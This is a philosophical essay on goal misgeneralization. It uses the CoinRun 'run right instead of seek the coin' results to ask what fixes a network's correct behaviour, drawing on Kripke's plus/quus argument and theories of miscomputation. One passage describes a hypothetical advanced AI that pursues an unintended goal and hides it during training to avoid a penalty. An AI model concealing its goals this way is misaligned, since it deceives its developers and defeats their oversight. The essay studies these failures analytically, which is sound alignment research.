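# Correctness conditions and the normativity of rules in claims of goal misgeneralization

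## What a claim of goal misgeneralization says

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system, despite correct training feedback, competently pursues an unintended goal in a setting it did not meet in training. AI safety researchers worry about this because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that merely breaks down. Anyone who applies the term is also judging that the system ought to have behaved differently on inputs its training never covered, and it is not obvious what could make such a judgement true.

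The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play a version in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The network usually steered the player to the right-hand end of the level instead of to the coin.

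### Training, reward and distribution shift

A neural network maps inputs to outputs using many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In CoinRun, the input is the picture on the screen and the output is the next move. To train the network, a computer runs it on training data, calculates a score for its outputs, changes the parameters slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. When a lower score is better, the score is called the training loss.

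The CoinRun agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which reward plays this part and there is no list of right moves to compare with. The network acts in an environment, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Engineers call the resulting system an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode, and 0 for everything else. They trained their agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

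Training rewards the network only for what it does on the levels it plays. A policy that heads for the coin and one that heads right earn the same reward on every level where the coin is at the right-hand end, so the reward does not distinguish them. They behave differently only under a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those the system receives later. Moving the coin is a modest shift, since the enemies, obstacles and controls stay the same.

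### What happened when the coin moved

Counting the coins collected would not have revealed the failure. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. An agent on its way to the end of a level often runs into the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the remaining difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show the trained agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lies in view behind it.

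Other comparisons also suggest, on balance, that the coin had little influence on where the agents went. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss a coin that it could not see. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it slightly. But when Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or not.

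The failure was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0% to 20% of the training levels. Randomizing 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher percentages reduced them further. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere.

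The 2% does not carry over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three small maze games in which a wrong goal and the right one usually call for the same moves. Under standard training, the failure persisted in two of them until about 10% of the training levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1% was enough. They also proved that a small share can be insufficient. Suppose an episode can earn at most 1 point and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then scores, on average, at most α below the best possible score. Real training stops within some margin ε of that best score, so it can end with this policy whenever α is no larger than ε.

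### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues write *R* for the reward that training maximizes. In their informal wording, goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting "because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward", *R′*. They call *R* the "intended objective", or intended goal, and *R′* the "behavioral objective", or behavioural goal. A behavioural goal is a goal that describes well what a system does in a given setting. Calling something a behavioural goal does not assume that the network contains a representation of it.

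The formal version has to fix when behaviour counts as goal-directed at all. For this Langosco and colleagues borrow a comparison between "agents" and "devices" that Laurent Orseau and colleagues worked out in 2018. Take a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did in one episode. Perhaps something in pursuit of a goal produced it. Each candidate reward function *R* then gives τ some probability, and each candidate has a prior weight η, which expresses how plausible it was beforehand. The weighted sum is the agent mixture:

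$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau \mid R)$$

Alternatively, a device, meaning a rule for responding to inputs that serves no goal, may have produced τ. The device mixture, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of weighted sum, but over these rules instead of the reward functions.

Under this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new setting is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

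Langosco and colleagues tested the comparison on artificial trajectories in a 20-by-20 grid. One walker went to the goal wherever it was, another went to the square where the goal had been in training, and a third moved at random unless it came upon a memorized path. The third walker received a probability of about 0.07 of being an agent, while the other two each received 0.9999. The mixtures therefore distinguish competent from incompetent behaviour, but distinguishing the right goal from the wrong one depends entirely on the clause about low reward.

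Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers every kind of learning system, and they begin with misgeneralization in general. Their definition uses a target mapping $f^*$ from inputs to outputs, which the designers want the system to learn, a family of mappings $f_\theta$, one for each setting θ of the network's parameters, and a scoring function *s* that evaluates any of these mappings on a dataset. Misgeneralization can occur when two settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which of them training produces depends on the built-in biases of the network and the training method, and on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters.

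For *goal* misgeneralization they add three conditions on the model in the test setting:

- Its capabilities include those necessary to achieve the intended goal. A model is capable of a task if someone could quickly tune it to do the task well, relative to training a model from scratch.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, "given by scoring function s". Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it, without further tuning, as performing that task well.
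- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They call their account of capability provisional, and they apply the definition to cases that range from grid games to large language models.

### The parts of the claim

Taken together, the definitions give a claim of goal misgeneralization four parts: what the system did, which goal describes that behavior, what the system could have done, and what it should have done.

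A recording shows what the system did, but identifying the goal that describes its behavior takes more work because several goals can fit the same run. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going right, through the wall, in all 114 cases in which it reached one, so "move right" describes its policy better than "move to the wall". However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates near the wall, so a single network need not fit a single goal. Such results can be wrong or incomplete, but they are ordinary empirical results that further experiments can correct.

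Only Shah and colleagues require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. This condition excludes systems that fail because they are incapable. It is not clear whether the CoinRun agent meets it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. But capability in this sense depends on what the agent could do after quick tuning. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 further steps on levels with the coin moved, using a reward that their own algorithm had inferred and a person had selected. The agent then collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The original training took 200 million steps, so this counts as quick tuning. However, they did not compare it with training from scratch, as the definition requires, so the result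 is decent evidence of capability but not proof.

The remaining part of the claim concerns what the system should have done. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, the standard for this is *R*, the reward that trained the agent. The phrase "intended objective" treats *R* as what somebody intended, without further argument. Judging that the agent did badly then means applying *R* to levels on which the agent never trained. In the grid experiment, the researchers simply marked one square in each grid as the intended goal. Because the mark had changed, the walker that went to the old square counted as failing, even though it followed the same policy that had counted as successful in the training grids.

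Shah and colleagues introduce the standard in more than one place. They write that in a good example the model should "behave badly" in the new setting, and their definition refers to the intended goal as "given by scoring function s". Elsewhere in the paper, they distinguish the "ideal objective", which is the good behaviour the designers have in mind, from the "design objective", which is their attempt to formalize it as *s*. The "revealed objective" is whatever best describes the system's behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is then a gap between the design objective and the revealed one. On that reading, anything the designers wanted but did not capture in *s* has no bearing on whether the system misgeneralized. Yet for one of their language-model examples, they list the intended goal as "Be helpful, truthful, and harmless", which seems much closer to a description of what the designers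 want than to a scoring function.

Later work has mostly not separated the designer's intended goal from the reward function. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "true goal" interchangeably with the designer's intended goal, and treat the true goal mathematically as a reward function. They do state the assumption that makes this harmless, which is that a reliable reward for the true goal is available on the levels where the goals conflict. They add that it may not be available in practice.

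### Reward misspecification

Goal misgeneralization can be distinguished from reward misspecification only if what was intended is separate from what was scored. Reward misspecification is a fault in the training feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Those systems did what the feedback favoured, which was the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the system scores poorly on the reward used to train it, as Langosco and colleagues point out.

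Judging whether a reward is correctly specified requires comparing it with something else, presumably what its designers wanted. So when researchers report that an agent misgeneralized although its reward was correct, they have judged the reward by the designers' intention and then judged the agent's behaviour by the reward. Nobody notices this change of standard in CoinRun, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and the rule "10 points for the coin" applies just as well wherever the coin lies.

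Langosco and colleagues' second maze experiment is a less clear case. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. At test, the maze held a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way). The training rewards fit a rule about colour as well as a rule about shape. The researchers say this is goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Neither the agent's behaviour nor the rewards it received can establish whether that condition holds.

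Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied choices of this kind on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, one object at a time, and then observed each agent in two-object mazes covering all 276 pairings of 24 objects. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Brown and Young also observe that the training objective does not constrain what an agent does with a novel pair. They can describe and predict an agent's preferences without calling any of them a mistake.

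One could treat the CoinRun agent in the same way, and record that it prefers the right-hand end of the level to the coin. Saying that it misgeneralized adds that it should have gone for the coin, even in levels that played no part in training. What makes this true could be the designers' intentions, the reward, the training history, the data, or the use to which people put the system, or it may be that none of these does.

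## Kripke's sceptical argument and its normativity condition

The philosophy of language offers a way to test these candidates. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that had struck him in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. It concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means one thing rather than another by a word. Kripke wrote about what people mean by the plus sign, but the difficulty he raised is that finitely many past cases have to settle what is right in cases nobody has met. Anyone who says that the CoinRun agent should have gone for the coin faces the same difficulty.

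### Plus and quus

Most people assume that someone who has learned to add has grasped a rule, and that the rule settles the answers to sums she has never done. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, since a person can do only finitely many sums in a lifetime. Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125.

A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5. In the past, he suggests, Jones used "plus" and "+" for a function called quaddition, or "quus":

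$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two functions agree on every sum Jones has done. Both give 22 for 12 and 10, and 112 for 56 and 56. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125, but quaddition gives 5, because its first line applies only when both numbers are below 57 and neither is. If Jones meant quaddition all along, she has just made a mistake.

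Kripke distinguishes two ways in which 125 can be correct, in passages that Guardo (2023) quotes at length in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge*. The sceptic accepts that 125 is correct in the arithmetical sense, since it is the sum of 68 and 57. He doubts only that it is correct in what Kripke calls the "metalinguistic" sense, which requires that "plus", as Jones used the word, stood for addition.

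Kripke calls the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild" and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, something about Jones must make it false. Her past answers cannot do this, because they would have been the same either way. Refuting quus alone would not help much, since endlessly many other functions agree with addition so far and depart from it later.

The sceptic asks about the past because he has to use words to state his challenge, so he cannot begin by doubting what they mean now. But if nothing made it true that Jones meant addition yesterday, nothing makes it true today. The argument also applies outside arithmetic. Everything Jones has called "green" might have been "grue", where a thing is grue if it is green before some future date and blue from then on.

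### Facts and knowledge

Kripke's sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes 125 the right answer. Kripke denies that the sceptic is asking how Jones can know what she meant. He writes that even an omniscient being would find nothing that separates the plus hypothesis from the quus hypothesis.

Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), defends the usual view that the argument's talk of knowledge is a dramatic device. When Descartes worried that he might be dreaming and not sitting by the fire, there was a fact about where he was, but he could not be sure of it. Kripke's sceptic holds that there is no fact for Jones to be sure of. Miller explains that Hannah Ginsborg reads the argument differently. On her reading, the sceptic first shows that Jones does not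 know how she ought to answer, and then adds that nobody can mean anything by a word without such knowledge. Both readings lead to the same conclusion about the facts.

This point matters for networks because engineers can come close to the access that the sceptic grants. They can save every parameter, training level and reward. If the complete record does not settle whether the agent should have gone for the coin, examining it more closely will not help.

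Kripke argues by elimination. He considers various kinds of fact that might make it true that Jones meant addition, and rejects them all (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists ten). It then seems that "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". Kripke finds this conclusion intolerable, and the solution he attributes to Wittgenstein relies on agreement within a community of speakers.

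### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke places two conditions on any fact that could answer the sceptic. The first is that the fact must make it true that Jones meant plus and not quus, so it must settle the right answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs she will never encounter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls this the extensionality condition, and hardly anyone disputes it. The extension of a word is the set of things to which it correctly applies, so a fact that fits both green and grue does not settle the extension of "green".

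The fact must also show why Jones should answer 125. Kripke writes that directions for each new case must somehow be "contained" in the fact, since otherwise the sceptic is right to call her answer arbitrary. This requirement is the normativity condition, and philosophers disagree about how strong it is.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, reads the normativity condition modestly. If "green" means green, then it applies correctly to green things and to nothing else, and a theory of meaning has to identify a fact about the word from which these conditions of correct use can be read off. Ginsborg (2020), in *Going on as one ought*, argues that Kripke wanted more. On her reading, a speaker must be able to cite the fact to justify her answer, and the answer has to be right relative to how she used the word before. The texts seem to favour Ginsborg, since Kripke keeps returning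 to what past meanings require of future answers. Boghossian's version is easier to apply to things that cannot justify their answers.

### The dispositional reply

The reply that Kripke discusses most fully appeals to dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not the conditions ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, nobody had asked Jones for 68 + 57, but if somebody had, she would have said 125. On the dispositional view, the fact that she meant addition consists in facts of this kind.

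This improves on the appeal to past answers, because it rules out quus as first defined. Kripke nevertheless finds three faults in it.

One problem is that Jones's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition to agree with addition for every pair of numbers small enough for Jones to have a disposition to add them, and to give 5 for all other pairs, so that everything she would ever say fits both functions.

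A defender can answer that Jones would also give the right sums for huge numbers if she had a long enough life and a large enough brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would do with so much extra brain matter, and that she might go insane. Boghossian did not think this reply was enough, because physicists accept the ideal gas laws without knowing everything else that would be true if gases were ideal. But he conceded that only some idealizations are legitimate, since a tortoise does not have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. By 2015, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he took the problem more seriously. Jones would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess if her brain were the size of the universe, but that does not show that she has the potential to be world champion.

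Kripke's next complaint is that if a word meant whatever its speaker would apply it to, nobody could ever misapply a word. Suppose that Smith regularly forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. Most people would say that he means addition and gets it wrong. But if he means whatever function his answers fit, he means one on which 19 and 19 make 28, and he has answered correctly. Boghossian's example is that on a dark enough night, he would call a horsey-looking cow a "horse". A theory that equates the word's meaning with everything he would apply it to implies that "horse" means horse or cow, so he would have used the word correctly.

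Finally, a disposition is a fact about what Jones would say. Kripke argues that if she means addition and intends to keep to that meaning, she *should* say 125, whatever she will actually say. She may fail to do what her own intention requires because she is tired or the numbers are too long for her. In Kripke's words, the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

### Mistakes and "ought"

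Commentators use the phrase "normativity objection" for different parts of Kripke's argument. Boghossian uses it for both the complaint about mistakes and the complaint that "would" is not "should", and gives more weight to the first. Ginsborg (2011), in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules*, uses it only for the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats mistakes as a problem about normativity, while the Stanford entry treats them as a problem about extensionality. Kripke may have contributed to these differences, since, according to *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning*, neither he nor his followers ever spelled the argument out in full.

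The two complaints are different, because a theory could meet one and not the other. Jared Warren has proposed, roughly, setting aside the dispositions that lead to mistakes. He would count only the answers that Jones is stably disposed to give in normal situations, when she is not drunk or exhausted, for example. The Stanford entry objects that his definition of "normal" would have to guarantee that these answers are correct. It is hard to see how it could do so without assuming that she means addition, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

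But suppose Warren could meet this objection. His theory would then sort all of Jones's answers into correct ones and mistakes, and Boghossian asks what would be left to explain. If the favoured conditions are those in which her mind is functioning properly, perhaps normativity is just the difference between how she would answer in those conditions and how she does answer.

Ginsborg thinks something is still missing. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water but does not dissolve in a saturated solution, and nobody says that the undissolved salt is failing to do as it ought. The example shows that a gap between actual and ideal behaviour does not by itself create an "ought". It does not refute Boghossian's suggestion, though, because he appeals to proper functioning, and salt has no proper functioning. His suggestion works only if someone can explain proper functioning without already assuming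 a standard.

A theory could also have the opposite defect and supply an "ought" without allowing for mistakes. For example, although an order to do whatever one is going to do anyway is still an order of sorts, nobody can disobey it.

### Simplicity and further rules

Kripke argues that the greater simplicity of addition does not establish that Jones meant addition rather than quaddition. Simplicity helps people choose between hypotheses when they cannot observe the fact directly, but the sceptic claims that there is no fact about which one Jones meant. Even an omniscient being, who would not need to guess, would find none. Jones also does not seem to learn what she means by looking for the simplest theory of her past answers.

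The philosopher David Lewis gave simplicity a larger role. In a 1983 paper he proposed that some properties are more natural than others, and that this naturalness is part of what makes it true that people mean one thing rather than another. He wrote that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because it consists of doing one thing with small numbers or another with large ones, which makes it a less eligible candidate for what someone means.

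If Lewis is right, there is a fact that favours addition, and Kripke's reply about hypotheses does not apply. The Stanford entry reports two other worries. First, Lewis needed natural properties for his account of the laws of nature, and Boghossian sees no obvious way to extend the notion to mathematical functions. Second, others have argued that naturalness fails the normativity condition even if it meets the extensionality condition. The second worry seems more serious, because addition is a tidier function than quaddition, but that does not obviously give anyone a reason to compute it.

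Jones might instead say that she followed instructions and never relied on a list of past answers. To add *x* and *y*, she counts out *x* marbles into one heap and *y* into another, pushes the heaps together, and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only finitely many times. Perhaps by "count" she meant "quount", where quounting a heap gives the same answer as counting it unless someone formed the heap from two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. Any further rule for interpreting "count" would also contain words that the sceptic can reinterpret. The regress stops only at a rule that nobody can misread, and the sceptic asks what could give a rule that property.

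Some philosophers respond that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which nobody can explain in other terms. Boghossian favours a view of this kind in his 1989 survey. Kripke concedes that such a view may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate", because it leaves unclear how a finite state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many addition problems.

### From a speaker to a policy

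The argument carries over to a learned policy with "seek the coin" in place of plus and "run right" in place of quus. The training levels, which are "only a finite number of examples" (Kripke, quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*), fit both rules. The two rules lead to different behaviour only when the researchers move the coin.

Shah and colleagues call the designers' specification correct in such cases. But rewards that fit both rules are equally correct for both. To call the specification correct as a specification of *coin-seeking*, we already need something that determines which of the two rules it extends to the new levels.

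Google DeepMind (2022) makes a point about AI safety that looks similar to the sceptic's. It describes two advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and one that pursues some other goal but hides this to avoid a penalty. The two behave alike in training, so training could produce either. The question here is which system training will produce, and later behaviour can in principle answer it. Even with that answer, the sceptic would still ask what makes one course of action the right one, given everything the system does and would do.

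*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the quus argument to large language models. It concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses of language cannot capture what expressions mean. The premise about finite uses is sound, but the argument applies to people as well as machines. Jones's past uses were also finite, and if Kripke is right, her dispositions and instructions do not fix what she meant either.

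The finiteness of dispositions matters less when the question is what a network should do. The parameters of a network like CoinRun's fix the probability of each move for every picture that can appear on the screen, and there are only finitely many such pictures. So there is a definite mapping from pictures to move probabilities, at least if one ignores the possibility that the computer breaks down, which Kripke discusses in his remarks on machines.

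The problem of mistakes is more serious for the CoinRun agent than for Jones, because Jones's dispositions at least favour the answer everybody thinks is right, while the agent's favour the wrong one. If the agent's rule is whatever its behaviour fits, then its rule is roughly "run to the right", and it followed that rule very well when researchers moved the coin. Researchers infer a behavioural goal from what an agent does, so they cannot also use that goal to show that the agent did the wrong thing.

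"Run right" is also a much more reasonable rival than quus. It may even be the simpler rule, since a player can follow it without keeping track of the coin. Anyone who uses simplicity to identify the correct rule therefore risks concluding that the agent made no mistake.

Ginsborg's answer to Kripke has a similar problem. She describes a child who has learned to count by twos from examples, says "42" after "40", and insists that this is what comes next, although she cannot state any rule. Ginsborg concludes that there is a kind of "ought" that depends on what came before and not on a rule already in mind. Miller disputes that this answers the sceptic. Even if it does, it works best where one continuation seems obvious to people. Someone who had seen only the CoinRun training levels could reasonably continue in either way.

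Kripke's "ought" also depends on Jones's intention to keep to what she meant. The CoinRun agent presumably has no such intention, and nobody expects it to justify its moves. Instead, the person who says that it misgeneralized has to justify that claim. That person can look for the relevant fact beyond the agent, in its designers, its reward or its users, which gives them more places to look than there were with Jones. But the sceptic's argument may also apply there. A designer's instruction to "get the coin" consists of words, and the sceptic can reinterpret them as he reinterpreted "count".

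Guardo adds that the challenge also applies to old cases. Even if Jones had answered 125 to this question many times, the right answer would depend on what she meant, not what she had said. The same holds for levels on which the agent trained. A rule might require it to seek the coin in those levels until training ends and avoid it there afterwards. Claims of goal misgeneralization presuppose that behaviour that was right on a level in training is still right when that level comes up again. This assumption is sensible, but it needs a standard to support it just as much as claims about new levels do.

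The largest difference is in what follows if the sceptic wins. If there are no facts about meaning, the sceptic's own words mean nothing, and Boghossian argues that nobody can stably hold such a view. This is a strong reason to think the argument goes wrong somewhere, even if people cannot say where. Denying that there is anything a network ought to do has no comparable consequence. People could still describe, predict and dislike what the CoinRun agent does. So nobody can defend a standard for networks merely by saying that there has to be one.

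### Three tests for a standard

A standard of correctness for a network is whatever is supposed to determine which output is right for each input. Kripke's discussion provides three tests for any proposed standard. Commentators disagree about where the problem of mistakes belongs, so treating it as a separate test is clearest.

- **The extensionality condition.** The candidate must pick out one rule over all its rivals, including on inputs that nobody has met. In CoinRun it must favour "seek the coin" over "run right", and also over stranger rules such as "seek the coin, except in levels where it lies on the left".
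- **Room for error.** The candidate must be able to count what the system actually does as wrong. The agent's full set of dispositions fails this test, however precisely it settles what the agent will do.
- **The normativity condition.** The candidate must show what the system ought to do, and not only what it does or would do. A complete list of the moves that some ideal player would make could pass the other two tests and still fail this one, because it leaves open why the agent should play like that player.

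## Why a machine's error depends on the program it is meant to run

Kripke also applied his argument to machines. He argued in a long footnote to the 1982 book, and more fully in lectures in 1984, that nothing in a computer's physical make-up determines what counts as a malfunction. He did not publish the lectures, but *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner 2011) and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstruct the argument from transcripts and recordings.

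Kripke's target was functionalism. On the version he discussed most, a mind relates to a brain roughly as a program relates to the computer that runs it. A functionalist who says that Jones is multiplying in her head has to explain what makes it true that her brain is running a multiplication program. The same question arises for pocket calculators and neural networks.

### Multiplication and nultiplication

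A program is abstract, so different machines can perform the same step in different ways. To "carry the one", an old adding machine turns a gear and an electronic one sends a pulse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes Wittgenstein's 1939 remark that nothing in the symbol for a connecting rod corresponds to the rod's expanding or contracting. Physical machines, unlike abstract ones, overheat and eventually break, so none matches its program perfectly.

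Suppose that a calculator has always given the right product. Burgess introduces a rival to multiplication, which he calls "nultiplication":

$$\text{nult}(x, y) = \begin{cases} x \times y & \text{if } x, y < N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

He lets *N* be a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. (Computers do multiply numbers with hundreds of digits, so *N* needs to have more digits than any machine could store.) Multiplication and nultiplication then agree on every problem that anyone will ever give the calculator. The quus example relied on the difference between past sums and new ones, but here even the complete record of the calculator's use fits both mappings.

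Kripke argues that we cannot show that a calculator multiplies by saying it would give the product of larger numbers if it had enough memory and never broke down, because we must already know its program to tell what counts as a breakdown. Suppose somebody adds the memory, enters two numbers above *N*, and gets 0. This is a malfunction if the calculator is running a program for multiplication, but it is the correct output if the program is for nultiplication, in which case giving the true product would be a malfunction. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends the point to each step of a computation, where the same event can be normal under one mapping and a breakdown under another.

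Kripke's doubts about what Jones would say if she had a bigger brain were partly about whether anybody could know. The calculator raises a further problem, because we can stipulate exactly what it would do and still not know whether that would be an error.

### Malfunctioning as a relation

According to Burgess, the most important observation in Kripke's whole discussion is that "*x* is malfunctioning" is short for "*x* is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of program *y*". The short phrase looks as if it describes a physical property of *x*, like "*x* is hot", but a machine malfunctions when it does not do what it is supposed to do, and physics has no notion of what a thing is supposed to do. Physical facts about the machine can settle whether the complete phrase is true once somebody specifies *y*, but they do not specify *y*.

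Strictly, the phrase needs another variable for how someone reads the machine's states as steps of the program. Take an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, this is an AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate is an OR-gate, which outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. Burgess leaves this complication aside, and it makes little difference for the CoinRun agent because the game fixes which output makes the player jump.

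People seldom notice when a claim of error leaves out the program, because they usually know who built the machine and what for. Kripke therefore considers a machine that just fell from the sky. Someone who found it could measure every part and predict everything it will do, but would still have to choose a program before calling any of its behaviour a fault. Kripke thinks that the brain is in this position, since no human being designed it. The CoinRun agent does have designers, and their intentions are an obvious place to look for the program, but those intentions are facts about the designers, not about the agent.

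Several readers of *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012), a blog post on the argument, objected that an engineer could open the machine and look at the wiring. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that past outputs are the only evidence, because the wiring shows what the machine will do with inputs it has never received. However, another reader pointed out that inspecting a typical computer would show that it does *not* add. In a register of 32 binary digits, the largest whole number is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. The computer has either made a mistake in addition or correctly performed a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and the circuit diagram is the same in either case. Programmers tell which it is by consulting the manual or by asking what they wanted the sum for.

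### Stabler's reply

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) denies that there is a vicious circle. Roughly, on the standard account, a physical system computes a mapping if its physical states correspond to the inputs, steps and outputs of a program and follow one another as the program requires. Stabler holds that "a very minor and natural elaboration" of this account is enough to answer Kripke.

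One natural elaboration states the ideal conditions in purely physical terms. For the calculator, these might be a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees, a 5-volt supply, no broken wires, and somebody adding memory whenever it runs out. These conditions do not mention multiplication, so anyone can check whether they hold without knowing the program. If the calculator would give the product of any two numbers under these conditions, then it is an objective fact that it computes multiplication under them. So the charge of circularity, as Buechner states it, seems to fail.

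But there are many such lists of operating conditions. Suppose that at 60 degrees one component switches late, and the calculator regularly drops a carry. Under a list that specifies 60 degrees, it computes a different mapping, and this is as objective a fact as that it multiplies when cool. Someone who says that the hot calculator is malfunctioning has decided that the cool conditions set the standard. Neither list contains a reason for that choice, which is presumably that people want a calculator to multiply correctly and it does so when cool.

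The reply is therefore better as a defence of computational explanation than as an account of error. It may well save the claim that physical systems compute particular mappings, as Stabler wanted, but it does not establish which of the mappings a system computes under different conditions is the one it *should* compute.

Stabler describes Kripke's problem as one about mappings with infinitely many possible inputs, but the CoinRun network has only finitely many possible inputs, all of them pictures. For the same reason, another difficulty in Kripke's lecture has little force here. Kripke explained that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length, because it needs to remember little more than the carry, but cannot multiply them. We can grant Stabler that there is a definite mapping from pictures to moves and still ask what is wrong with it, which is the question that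 matters for a trained network.

### The dispute over miscomputation

Philosophers of computing call errors of this kind "miscomputation", meaning a computation that goes against what the system is supposed to compute. Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, gives the example of a bug in the part of Intel's Pentium chip that did arithmetic with fractions. The bug produced wrong results and eventually led Intel to recall the processor. Piccinini applies the demand for room for error to computers, objecting to theories on which a system computes any mapping that fits its behaviour. Some mapping fits whatever a chip does, so on such a theory the Pentium's wrong results were not errors.

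In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error, which he called errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) describes errors of functioning as failures in the physical execution of a program and errors of conclusion as failures in its design. Dewhurst notes that Turing thought abstract machines could not, by definition, make errors of functioning.

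Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, divided the errors more finely, according to the level at which they arise. In conventional software, somebody first writes a functional specification, which lays down what the system should do. Others turn this into a design, then an algorithm, then code, and finally a machine runs the code. Buda and colleagues list four kinds of error in the scheme:

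- Mistakes are conceptual errors, as when a designer misunderstands what the client asked for.
- Failures are material errors, such as an algorithm that implements its specification poorly.
- Slips are errors of syntax or meaning in the code, most of which programming tools now catch.
- Operational malfunctions are hardware faults that occur while the program is running.

Fresco and Primiero observe that the word "malfunction", as philosophers apply it to artefacts in general, covers only one type of miscomputation. Their scheme helps locate where an error entered by comparing each level with the one above. It therefore needs a specification at the top, which it takes from the intention of whoever ordered the system.

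Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, objects that other philosophers have explained how a computer can fail but not how a failure can still be a computation. "To miscompute is to compute", he writes. He imagines three devices of the same kind, each of which should output a low voltage when both inputs are low. The first does, the second outputs 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing. Only the second miscomputes, because the third is not computing at all.

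An account of miscomputation then has to specify what the 9-volt device computes and what it should compute. For Tucker, what a device computes depends only on its internal organization. In philosophers' terms, it is fixed "narrowly". What the device should compute is fixed "widely", because it depends at least partly on things outside the device, such as its designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system. A designer might want a device that distinguishes three ranges of voltage and accidentally build one that distinguishes two. The device then miscomputes, because it computes one mapping when it should compute another.

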